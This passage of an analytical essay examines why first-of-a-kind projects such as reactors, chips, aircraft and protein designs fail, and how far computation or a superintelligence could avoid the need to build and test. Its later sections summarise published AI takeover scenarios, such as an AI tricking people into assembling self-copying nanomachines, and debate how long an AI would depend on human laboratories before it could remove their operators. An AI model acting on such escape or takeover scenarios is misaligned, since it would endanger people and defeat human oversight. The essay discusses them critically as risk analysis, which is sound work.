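Kemper's budget and Flamanville's schedule may have been institutional failures rather than failures of thinking. If Kemper's executives misled shareholders, as the shareholders alleged in a lawsuit, someone knew the budget was unrealistic. Flamanville's schedule would also be an institutional failure if EDF's engineers had privately thought it impossible.

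Thirteen hand-picked cases can't be used to estimate percentages for projects in general. Investigators found these failures interesting enough to explain, so the sample probably over-represents dramatic breakdowns compared with slow drawings and idle crews. Each case also counts once, whatever it cost. EDF attributed less than a third of the Flamanville overrun to mishaps and first-of-a-kind problems.

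Hindsight makes failures look easier to prevent than they were. Mitsubishi warned at the start of its root cause report that much of the information in it had not been available to the designers. The warning was self-serving but true. A test looks cheap once everybody knows which test to run. Suppose a plant has 200 parts that might vibrate, crack or wear out, and checking each one costs 0.5% of the budget. Each check is cheap by the 1% limit, but all 200 would double the cost of the plant. Some of the failures in the institutional column may have been reasonable gambles that went badly.

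One cause can also make another harder to see. At the Australian nickel plants, haste kept the owners from doing the tests that would have exposed the weaknesses of the equipment. An investigator will call the failure institutional or physical depending on whether they focus on the haste or the broken equipment, but neither cause would have done the same damage alone. Even if the owners had slowed down, they would still have had to pay for the tests and wait for the results.

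Institutional problems can stop a project before its physical problems come to light. The AP1000s at V.C. Summer and the German breeder reactor SNR-300 never ran, so their histories include only problems of planning, construction and politics, not any that the first year of operation might have revealed.

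## How far can calculation replace building and testing?

A failure counts as physical if nobody could have foreseen it without building or testing something. Better computer models leave fewer failures in this category, because a good enough simulation can replace a test. How many they can remove depends on why calculations go wrong.

### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a computer model by checking whether the program solves its equations correctly. They validate it by comparing its predictions with measurements to see whether those equations describe the real thing.

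Verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, can be done without a laboratory. A program that calculates the flow through a pipe divides the pipe into small cells, and smaller cells give smaller errors. Suppose the program predicts a pressure drop of 100 kilopascals, then 108 with cells half the size, then 110 after another halving. The change shrank from 8 to 2, a factor of four, so the next halvings should add about 0.5 and then 0.125, bringing the prediction towards about 110.7. An engineer would be fairly satisfied that the program solves its equations. But if a gauge on the real pipe reads 140, perhaps because the equations describe a smooth pipe and the real one is rough inside, using smaller cells will not correct the prediction.

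The flow code used for San Onofre had the wrong tube gap, which was close to a verification error. The vibration model also left out an important movement, and only an experiment could have shown that.

A model can also pass its validation tests and fail outside their range. The National Ignition Facility in California uses 192 laser beams to crush a capsule of hydrogen until it undergoes fusion. Its designers had compared their codes with experiments on smaller lasers, and expected the fuel to ignite by 2012. The early shots released several times less energy than the simulations predicted, partly because a thin plastic membrane holding the capsule in place disturbed the implosion. In December 2022, after a decade of experiments, the fuel released more energy than the lasers delivered for the first time.

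### Unknown starting conditions

Even with a perfect model of soil, engineers cannot predict how a building will settle unless they know what soil is there. Forty boreholes, each 10 centimetres wide, on a site 200 metres square would sample about one part in 127,000 of its area, and engineers would have to guess what soil lies under the rest.

Impurities and welds raise the same problem. A calculation based on the specification of Flamanville's reactor lid would have missed the excess carbon in the steel. Reducing this uncertainty takes measurement rather than calculation, though measuring is usually much cheaper than building the plant and finding out.

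### Known laws that cost too much to solve

Physicists have known the equations of fluid flow since the nineteenth century, but turbulent flow is hard to compute because it contains eddies of many sizes, down to fractions of a millimetre. The computation needed to follow all of them grows roughly with the cube of the Reynolds number, which rises with speed and size. Simulating a pipe ten times as wide, with the same fluid at the same speed, therefore takes about 1,000 times as much computation. Engineers normally average out the eddies and represent their effect with formulas whose constants come from experiments.

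The chemistry of a material follows in principle from the Schrödinger equation, which governs its electrons. Electrons repel one another, so a program can't work out where one goes without considering all the others. Suppose N electrons can occupy N orbitals (the regions open to an electron), and half of them spin each way. The number of arrangements that an exact calculation must consider is

(number of ways to choose N/2 orbitals from N)²

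| Electrons | Arrangements | Cost of adding the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63,504 | – |
| 20 | 34 billion | × 540,000 |
| 30 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | × 700,000 |
| 40 | 1.9 × 10²² | × 790,000 |

If computing power for a given budget doubled every two years, going from exact calculations on 20 electrons to exact calculations on 30 would take nearly 40 years. In 2024 chemists did an exact calculation on propane, which has 26 electrons, using the smallest standard set of orbitals. It included 1.3 trillion arrangements of the electrons. A speck of steel has too many electrons for any computer to handle this way.

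Chemists therefore approximate. Density functional theory uses the density of electrons at each point in space and ignores their individual arrangements. Its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, while that of GW, a more accurate method, grows with about the fourth power. Going from 100 electrons to 110 takes 33% more time with density functional theory and 46% more with GW, so ten extra electrons are no longer a problem, but large systems still are. If a 100-electron calculation takes one minute with density functional theory and 100 minutes with GW, a 1,000-electron calculation takes about 17 hours with the first and nearly two years with the second.

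The approximations used to calculate a material's properties reduce accuracy. The band gap, for example, is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a material, and it sets the colour of an LED. The simplest version of density functional theory predicts less than half of silicon's true band gap. Careful GW calculations come much closer, but can still be off by 8% for a crystal as simple as diamond.

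Machine learning had moved these limits a long way by 2026. Programs trained on density functional results can approximate them with a tiny fraction of the computing, so researchers can simulate far more atoms for far longer, but the programs also reproduce the errors of the theory. In 2025 Microsoft researchers set out to reduce those errors with a model called Skala, which supplies the part of density functional theory that chemists have to approximate. They trained it on more accurate calculations that take more computing. Skala's typical error was below one kilocalorie per mole, about the accuracy that chemists want for predicting reactions. That figure is for the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, a much easier calculation than modelling a steel full of defects.

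One pessimistic conclusion from this is that many designs will always need experiments. A new machine usually depends on a chain of predictions, each starting from the uncertain result of the one before, so every extra prediction lowers the chance of success, as every extra new step does in a plant. A more intelligent designer would find better approximations, but no person or machine can get around a mathematical limit on how accurate an answer can be for a given amount of computing.

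However, the exponential growth in computation applies to methods that give exact answers for any material, while designers need only good enough answers for a material they may be free to choose. Protein folding, for example, looks hopeless as a general problem, but evolution has kept proteins that fold reliably, and AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to predict their shapes from many thousands of measured ones without solving the underlying equations. A proof that one method is too slow therefore does not rule out another. This argument is weakest when the designer cannot avoid a material that is hard to predict, such as the ore in a mine.

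First-of-a-kind projects often have to handle loose solids, which are hard to simulate. In RAND's study of process plants, projects did badly when engineers had to calculate heat and mass balances from theory, especially for solids. Modern process simulators are much better than the calculations of the 1960s and 1970s, especially for gases and liquids whose properties chemists have measured. But a cubic metre of one-millimetre grains contains about a billion grains, far more than engineers normally simulate individually. They usually simulate fewer, larger grains and adjust the friction between them until the result matches a test.

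### Materials that engineers know only from measurement

Engineers cannot yet use the positions of a steel's atoms to calculate how it will crack, corrode or swell after 40 years. Instead, they measure samples and fit a curve to the results, which is slow when the process itself is slow.

Inside a reactor, neutrons knock atoms out of their places in the metal. The unit of damage is the displacement per atom (dpa), and at 100 dpa the average atom has moved 100 times. The shortest possible test is

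years needed = dose the part must survive ÷ dose per year in the test reactor

Many water-cooled test reactors deliver about 5 dpa a year to steel, and fast test reactors such as Russia's BOR-60 can reach about 20. The doses in the table are round figures.

| Part | Lifetime dose (dpa) | Years at 5 dpa a year | Years at 20 dpa a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall of a water-cooled reactor's pressure vessel | 0.1 | 0.02 (a week) | 0.005 (two days) |
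| Steel beside the core of a water-cooled reactor, after 80 years | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Fuel cladding meant to last longer in a fast reactor | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Cladding for a "travelling wave" reactor, which would burn its fuel for decades | 500 | 100 | 25 |

The times don't include making the samples, waiting for them to become less radioactive, or examining them. If the first alloy fails, the whole process has to be repeated with another.

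Faster irradiation can also give misleading results. Some stainless steels hardly swell at first, then grow by about 1% in volume for every further dpa. This growth can start at a lower dose if the steel is irradiated more slowly. A quick test might therefore show almost no swelling at a dose where a part in a real reactor would already be swelling.

Beams of ions, or charged atoms, are far quicker. At a thousandth of a dpa per second, a beam can deliver 200 dpa in less than two and a half days. In 2014 a team led by Gary Was at the University of Michigan compared ion and neutron damage in a steel called HT9. One piece had received 155 dpa from neutrons in an American fast test reactor at an average of 443°C. The team bombarded steel from the same batch with iron ions to 188 dpa, at 460°C to compensate for the faster rate of damage. The swelling was nearly identical, and the size and number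 of other microscopic defects agreed within a factor of two.

This is good evidence that ion beams can reproduce the main changes inside that steel. But the team already had a neutron-damaged piece for comparison, and no such piece exists for a new alloy. The ions penetrate less than two thousandths of a millimetre, so nobody can cut an ordinary test bar from the damaged layer and break it to measure its toughness. The beam also doesn't expose the metal to hot coolant, stress or years of corrosion. Ion beams can help explain how damage builds up and quickly eliminate bad alloys, leaving fewer for the slow tests, but they can't yet replace the final slow test.

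### Interactions that nobody included

A model contains only what its makers put into it. Two hundred parts can interact in 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three, so engineers have to choose which interactions to calculate, and they can easily leave out one that matters. A modest calculation could have covered the physics that broke Monju's thermometer tube, but nobody thought to do one.

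With unlimited computing power, an engineer could simulate every atom in the plant. The simulation would automatically include all the interactions, and the behaviour of the materials would follow from the same equations. Most of the trouble with materials and forgotten interactions therefore comes from limited computing power. However, the engineer would still have to find out where the atoms were at the start.

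### Computer chips

Chip designers have some of the best simulators in engineering. Factories make transistors to a narrow tolerance, and a digital circuit ideally does exactly what its logic specifies, so uncertainty about materials matters much less than in a chemical plant. Mistakes are also expensive enough to justify careful checking, because correcting a chip takes new masks (the stencils used to print the circuit) and several more months.

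First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough for production. According to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported it, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens had previously reported about 30% over two decades and 24% in 2022. But the survey's organisers began recruiting participants differently in 2024, and Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* advises caution in comparing figures from before and after the change. The fall from 14.4% to 5% is therefore safer evidence than the fall from 30%.

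Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 604 people, 320 of whom worked on such chips. Five per cent of that group is only 16 people. Many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design. Siemens also sells software for checking chip designs, so it benefits when customers worry about failure.

A chip counts as a failure if it has even one fault serious enough to need a new version, so the rate does not mean that 95% of chip designs were bad. If a chip has 1,000 blocks, each with a 99.7% chance of being right, and the faults are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. With 400 equally reliable blocks, the chance would be 30%. Growth in size alone could therefore produce a fall like the one in the survey, though Siemens stresses that its data do not establish a cause.

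Chip engineers use "verification" more broadly than other modellers, to mean all checking of a design before manufacture. It takes up about half of a project's time and is still incomplete, partly because simulation is slow. A detailed simulation of a large chip might run 100 clock cycles a second, so simulating one second of work by a chip that runs a billion cycles a second would take about four months. Special hardware that imitates the chip at about a million cycles a second cuts this to 17 minutes, but the finished chip will run for years, with software that nobody has written yet. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that fail because their parts interact in ways that no team had checked, even though each block is correct and the software starts up in tests on this special hardware.

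AI tools have not reversed the trend so far. According to Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants use AI beyond trials, but only 9.0% have integrated it broadly into their checking, so it is too early to judge what the tools can do.

### Digitally designed aircraft

Boeing designed its 777 airliner entirely as three-dimensional computer models in the early 1990s. Engineers used the models to find parts that would collide or fail to meet, and Boeing skipped the usual full-size mock-up, apart from the nose. The parts fitted together much better than on earlier aircraft. The 777 first flew in June 1994 and entered service a year later, on schedule.

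The digital models of the Boeing 777, which is often cited as a machine that came out right first time, mainly solved a problem of geometry. They showed whether a pipe would hit a beam, which a computer can check almost perfectly because the designers decide where both go. Boeing still tested wings in wind tunnels, bent a complete airframe until its wings broke, and flew nine test aircraft. The wings broke at 154% of the highest load expected in service, against a required 150%. This was a very good prediction, but Boeing had been building and breaking similar aluminium wings for decades.

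Boeing says it tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767 around 1980, 18 for the 777 and 11 for the 787. Simulation eliminated most of the tests but not all of them, even though aircraft designers had an unusually large stock of measurements to draw on.

The 787 also had a detailed digital design, but its structure was mostly carbon fibre and its electrical system was new. In 2009 a ground test showed that the joint between the wings and the body was weaker than computer models had predicted, and Boeing delayed the first flight to reinforce it. The 787 entered service more than three years late. Boeing had also estimated that its lithium-ion batteries would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two failed in January 2013, when the fleet had flown about 52,000 hours.

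Two aircraft are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that the same firm's models were more reliable for a familiar structure than for a new one, even though similar tools were available for both.

### Designed proteins

Protein designers have published actual success rates, and their tests are cheap. A binder is a protein shaped to stick to a chosen target, such as a molecule involved in cancer. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design binders by reasoning and writing code. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five targets, and specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) stuck to their targets,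 with at least one success for each target.

Only 10.9% of the designs worked, although all of them had passed a computer screening. That rate is still useful, because if each design had an independent 10.9% chance of working, a researcher who ordered 20 would have a 90% chance of getting at least one that worked. RFdiffusion, a specialised program, reached 19% in its original paper, roughly a hundred times the rate of the older method its developers had used. The 10.9% and 19% rates come from different experiments, so they do not prove that the general model is worse.

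Success rates are higher for easier tasks. OpenAI's models also rewrote the binding parts of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) still bound. Starting from a structure that already works removes much of the uncertainty, just as a builder's second reactor is easier to build than its first.

The success of a design depends as much on the target as on the designer. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a larger campaign, in which the company's AI model Claude ran specialised design programs with almost no human help. Two outside laboratories found that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, and that Claude had succeeded on 14 of 15 targets. A single design picked at random would therefore have failed about 73% of the time. The success rate ranged from 90% on one target to zero on another, a bacterial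 protein with a smooth surface that offers little to hold on to. None of the 90 designs for that protein was confirmed to bind. If every design had a 27% chance, 90 failures in a row would be practically impossible, so the average is a poor guide to the next target. Biohub, a non-profit research institute, reports rates of 36–88% for small binders against five targets with its own specialised model.

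These rates measure only binding. Anthropic calls a strong binder just the first step towards a drug, which must also be safe, stable in the body and effective against the disease. Computer models of these other properties have far less data to learn from, and testing for them takes years.

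## Would a superintelligence avoid these failures?

A superintelligence is an AI that reasons far better than the best humans in every field. Some people expect one to design new kinds of machine that work the first time anybody builds them. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence for and against this is indirect.

A superintelligence might forecast more accurately, so that its machines cost what it expected and work as it predicted. It might also make the projects less difficult, so that they take less money and time. Forecasting costs accurately is easier than making the projects less difficult. RAND's equation predicted a 101% overrun for the invented jet-fuel plant, and a good forecaster could remove nearly all of it by doubling the initial estimate, but the plant would be no cheaper.

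### What better reasoning would change

A superintelligence should make few cognitive mistakes, since these are by definition the ones a better reasoner would have avoided. For example, it would not have promised to build Flamanville in 54 months, because EDF's record showed how unlikely that was. But overruns on past nuclear projects vary so much that even a perfect reasoner would have to give a very wide range for a new plant if it knew nothing else about it. Its forecasts would be right on average over many plants but often far off for a single one.

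Institutional failures depend on who is in charge. If 10,000 AI agents working around the clock at human speed could divide Flamanville's 20 million hours of engineering perfectly, they would finish in 83 days. A company that could get a complete design in three months would have much less reason to start construction without one.

Other institutional problems would remain. Lack of intelligence does not explain why British ministers went ahead with HS2 against their reviewers' doubts, or why American planners manipulated their forecasts. A promoter who owned a superintelligence could also ask it for a low estimate. If the AI ran the whole project, it might avoid many disputes between contractors, but courts and regulators could still stop the work, as a French court did twice at Superphénix.

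Physical failures would be the hardest for a superintelligence to avoid, because reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has taken. In the earlier tally, physical facts mattered in seven of the 13 failures, but in only three if longer and more expensive tests are allowed. How often a superintelligence would fail this way therefore depends on how many tests it needs and how well it chooses them.

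### Learning more from each experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity, makes the boldest case that one would need few tests. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set on an Earth where people of Einstein's ability are common. Stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that encodes a picture. After about 4.2 million flickers, the pattern stops for ten years, and then a second picture arrives. By the third picture, physicists have worked out much of the physics of the universe that sent it.

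The senders turn out to be slow thinkers who are running Earth as a simulation. Humans read a few of the senders' physics papers, work out how their version of proteins folds, and trick one of them into mixing vials that arrive by post. The contents assemble themselves into tiny machines. The takeover lasts three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans.

Yudkowsky argues that human scientists extract only a tiny part of the information in their data. He accepts that one bit of data, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But 20 well-chosen bits are enough to pick one possibility out of a million. An engineer who learns only that a tube leaked gains one bit, whereas a recording of how the tube vibrated beforehand may contain millions.

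The best-known claim in Yudkowsky's story is that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. A computational physicist argued in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that this is wrong or at least misleading. The claim is narrower than it sounds, because Yudkowsky adds that the superintelligence might prefer another theory. Even so, thinking of general relativity is different from knowing that it is true, and over a one-metre fall it changes the rate at which time passes by only about one part in 10¹⁶, which no webcam could record.

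Engineers usually need to know which of several possibilities is true. At San Onofre, a superintelligence would probably have taken the early laboratory evidence of in-plane vibration seriously. But it would then have had to build a mock-up or change the design, because nobody knew how firmly the tubes had to be held.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that even a very fast thinker must sometimes wait for results. But it could look for the answer in old data, find a quicker test, or run many unreliable tests at once and combine the results. It could also mix several experiments together and separate their effects afterwards, which makes sense if thinking takes fewer resources than testing.

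This last idea can save a lot of money. Suppose that one of a plant's 200 parts may be faulty and that, as in the earlier example, checking them all separately would double the plant's cost. An engineer could number the parts from 1 to 200 in binary, which takes eight digits, and run eight tests. The first test covers every part whose first digit is 1, the second covers every part whose second digit is 1, and so on. The pattern of failures gives the faulty part's number. If a combined test costs the same as a single one, testing costs 4% of the plant's budget instead of 100%. This method requires a test rig that can hold many parts, and it gets harder if several parts are faulty or if they fail only when they run together.

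A designer can also skip a test by preparing for every likely result. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites, whose makers designed them to work whether or not the clocks ran as Einstein's theory predicted. They also cite the Human Genome Project, which was expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget because researchers kept improving the slowest steps, and it mapped most of the genome in the last two years. This shows that clever people can speed up experimental work, but reading DNA means repeating one small task a huge number of times, so the project is more like a solar farm than a reactor.

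The AISafety.info answer *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?* adds that a superintelligence could survey every route to a technology and take the one that needs the fewest experiments, even if humans would have chosen another.

### Exploratory engineering

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology (building things with atomic precision), developed a way to study machines that nobody can build yet, which he calls exploratory engineering. A passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) compares it to the first phase of ordinary design, except that its purpose is to find out what later technology could do. The designer uses only well-understood physics and cautious assumptions, so the result is a lower bound on what is possible.

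Rockets are the standard example. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by a research group that studies trends in AI, notes that the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one got to space. The equation is

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass at the end)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air. Hydrogen burned with oxygen leaves a good engine at about 4.4 kilometres per second, so each tonne that reaches orbit needs about 8.5 tonnes at launch. Gunpowder, at roughly 1 kilometre per second, would need about 12,000 tonnes. Even if the hydrogen exhaust were 20% slower than expected, the figure would rise only to about 14 tonnes, which engineers can manage by dropping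 empty stages on the way up. Tsiolkovsky could be confident about liquid fuel without knowing how to build the engine.

The conclusion was correct, but nearly half of the launcher families in The Space Review's count still failed on their first orbital attempt. Exploratory engineering can show that some design will work, which is a much weaker claim than saying that the first one will work.

In excerpts from *Radical Abundance* in Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering*, Drexler says engineers can deal with ignorance by using safety margins. He points out that scientists look for the one correct theory, while engineers need only one design that works and can avoid whatever they don't understand. Designers make aircraft wings stronger than they need to be, so the wings stay on even though nobody fully understands how cracks grow in aluminium.

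Suppose engineers predict the load on each of a plant's 200 parts, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25% of the predicted load. If every part can bear 1.5 times its predicted load, about 2.3% of parts will fail, and the chance that all 200 survive is only 1%. If every part can bear twice its predicted load, that chance is over 99%.

But margins cost money, as the EPR's extra safety systems did. Adding margin everywhere makes surprises less likely but the project harder to build. A margin also protects only against effects that the designer has thought of. San Onofre's tubes had a calculated margin of two against sideways vibration, but they moved in another direction. A better reasoner would overlook fewer effects, though it's hard to say how many.

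The method also does little to predict dates. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson praised Drexler's physics but objected that it is as consistent with steady progress over several centuries as with a sudden leap. In 2013 Hanson guessed that full nanotechnology was one to three centuries away. A commenter replied that this assumed human minds would do the work. The last chapter of Drexler's own technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), describes several stages rather than a single leap. It works backwards from advanced factories through simpler, softer machines, each of which would help to build the next more advanced one.

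### The case that somebody still has to build and test

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, responds to Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI orders DNA online and persuades someone to mix the products into self-copying machines. It argues that a new kind of nanobot would need good laboratories, precise experiments and several failed prototypes, because existing data don't show how its parts would behave. An experienced engineer can often make a new circuit board work the first time, but only because other people have already tested every chip on it.

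The essayist also argues that an AI couldn't simulate everything, because physicists know the laws but solving them for large systems takes too much computation. An AI couldn't easily hide the work inside unrelated projects either, because experiments that don't involve nanomachines would reveal little about them.

A reply that appears to be by Yudkowsky compares this argument to ones from 2008 that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold, which is not a superintelligence, did it. Yudkowsky had expected only that an AI could choose special proteins that fold predictably, which is easier than predicting the folding of whatever evolution has produced. But AlphaFold learned from thousands of measured structures, and the essayist objects that no such collection exists for new molecular machines. Another commenter, more sympathetic to Yudkowsky, would not bet at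 even odds either way on whether a superintelligence could do it without any experiments.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that AI became good at programming because the internet is full of actual programs. For most other tasks, the internet has only descriptions and advice, so an AI that learns more from each example would have no examples to learn from. Simulated practice may not help, because an AI can't tell whether it is improving without some contact with the real task. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code that automatic graders accept on one well-known programming test.

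Reed was writing about skills rather than machines, but reactor builders have a similar problem. Some of the knowledge they lack is in company files, like the Taishan data that EDF struggled to get, and an AI could get it much faster by agreement with the companies than by experiment. The rest, such as how a new alloy behaves after ten years in a reactor, does not exist yet.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between the two camps. Drawing on economics, he argues that extra intelligence may add little once something else is in short supply, just as a factory with plenty of workers but few machines gains little from hiring another worker. His examples of such limits include scarce data and the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals take time to grow. He still expects powerful AI to deliver 50–100 years of progress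 in biology within 5–10 years, a tenfold speed-up.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slower change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan describes limits on how fast people can invent things, turn inventions into products and spread them through the economy. On this view, AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI isn't necessarily like earlier inventions just because its effects are slow at first. Both could be right about reactors for a while, because the first few years of a fast transformation would look much like those of a slow one at a construction site.

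Epoch AI argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI will become but have hardly tried to work out how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes that researchers pick a technology, make explicit assumptions about the AI, such as its speed and the number of copies, and estimate how long development would take. The group knows of only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

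Such an estimate is useful even though nobody can predict what a superintelligence would think of. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build something within five years, smarter ones could do it at least as fast. The estimate is therefore an upper limit on the time needed, and a superintelligence might be faster if it found a route that the estimator missed.

### What AI had done by late 2026

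AI's most spectacular results have come where checking is quick. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. That is about 100 years of nonstop work by a single agent. A computer checked the proof, so nobody had to build anything. The result is strong evidence that enormous amounts of good reasoning are now available, but it provides very little information about how welds crack.

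Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing. These are scientists' own impressions, and a larger backlog is not a bad thing if AI also helps to pick the best hypotheses to test. But the pattern is what one would expect if AI has sped up thinking more than experiments.

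There is no comparable evidence from nuclear construction of how much time or money AI saves, because every large reactor now running was designed before these AI systems existed. The nearest measured results are from protein design, where AI has greatly raised success rates, and chip design, where it has not yet reversed a fall in success rates.

### A timeline for a new reactor

A worked example of the kind Epoch AI suggests can show which steps of a project more thinking would shorten. Suppose a company wants to build a new type of fast reactor whose fuel sits in tubes of a new alloy. The tubes must survive a dose of 200 displacements per atom, which takes ten years to build up in a fast test reactor. The company waits for the test result before it seeks a licence.

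The design and licensing times come from Natrium, which TerraPower announced in August 2020. The company applied for a construction permit in March 2024, and the regulator finished its safety review in December 2025. The construction time is the average for China's first four AP1000s. The example allows five years for construction with a flawless design and no rework, roughly the planned time for China's second series. This is generous, since that series also benefited from practice.

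| Step | Years at today's pace | Years if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 3.5 | 0 |
| Testing the alloy (ten years in a reactor, plus two assumed for making, cooling and examining samples) | 12 | 12 |
| Licensing (half a year assumed for notices and hearings) | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Waiting for the reactor vessel (three years assumed to make it) | 0 | 1 |
| Construction and start-up | 9 | 5 |
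| **Total** | **26.2** | **18.5** |

Instant thinking cuts the total time by 29%. If the company had designed the plant during the alloy test, the original schedule would have been 22.7 years, and instant thinking would have cut it by less than a fifth.

At today's pace, crews need the vessel more than three years after the first concrete, which gives the factory enough time to make it. If they built at the pace of China's second series, they would need it after a year and a half and would have to wait. Speeding up one step often exposes a delay in another that the slower schedule had hidden.

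The table assumes that the first alloy passes its test. In general,

total time = thinking + number of rounds of testing × length of a round + building

Faster thinking shrinks the first term, but better thinking also cuts the number of rounds. Suppose each candidate alloy has an independent 30% chance of passing. A company that tests one at a time would need 3.3 rounds on average, or 40 years. If it tests ten at once, the chance that at least one passes is 97%, and the average falls to a little over 12 years. A superintelligence that could pick a winner from existing data would still need one 12-year round to prove it. Parallel tests and better guesses are partly substitutes, and neither shortens a round.

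The company could also change the plan. The next table starts from the 18.5-year schedule.

| Assumptions | Years to opening |
|---|---|
| Build while the alloy is still in the test reactor | 12 |
| Also open once samples have reached half the dose, and replace fuel early until the test catches up | 7 |
| Use a proven alloy, so no new test is needed | 6.5 |
| Proven alloy, and robots do the site work three times as fast | 4.2 |
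| The same, and the factory makes the vessel three times as fast | 2.2 |

Changing the alloy or the order of work saves more time than the instant thinking did, and is the kind of choice AISafety.info refers to. For example, the steel HT9 has already survived 155 displacements per atom in an American fast reactor. If it proved good enough, the company could avoid the 12-year test by giving up about a quarter of the fuel's life. A human engineer could make the same choice, and builders often prefer familiar materials. But the reactor would be less novel, and a plan that needed the full 200 displacements per atom for some other reason would still have to wait for the test.

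A careful owner might refuse to build the plant while its fuel alloy is still being tested, since a failed alloy could leave a finished plant without its intended fuel. Better predictions of the alloy's performance would reduce that risk. Robots would help most with site work, although concrete would still need time to harden. Faster site work is also of limited use until the factories speed up too. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects AI to get around obstacles like these by replacing whole processes instead of speeding up their parts. But a new way of making reactor vessels would itself be a first-of-a-kind project.

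None of these schedules accounts for faults that appear only after opening, such as the worn fuel grids at Taishan. A superintelligence could reduce that risk with margins, extra instruments and parts that are easy to replace, like the separate steam-generator units at Russia's BN-600. It would probably also recover faster, but some faults would still take years to appear.

### Facts in dispute, and what counts as slow

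Part of the dispute is factual. Yudkowsky thinks existing data already contain most of what a superintelligence would need to design molecular machines, and the nanobot essayist disagrees. They also disagree about whether approximations that need little computation are accurate enough for parts that the designer is free to choose, and so about how many rounds of testing would still be needed. The answer also depends on whether an AI would have laboratories and robots. The essayist grants that automated factories or capable humanoid robots would weaken the essay's argument, and expected it to hold for several years but not necessarily for several decades.

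Other disagreements are mostly about what counts as "slow". Amodei's tenfold speed-up, which he proposed for biology, would cut the 26-year reactor schedule to 2.6 years. That is close to the schedule in the last row of the table, which requires a proven alloy, fast robots and a faster factory. A utility would consider even 6.5 years extremely fast for a new type of reactor, while someone who expects a hostile AI to act within days would consider it very slow.

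The difference matters to the nanobot essayist because an AI that needs human laboratories for several years can't safely get rid of the people who run them. The essayist concludes that people could use that time to study and correct the AI, and that they would lose this advantage by giving it control of advanced laboratories early. The argument is less reassuring about threats that use existing technology because, as the essayist notes, an AI could cause a pandemic or a nuclear war without inventing any new machine.
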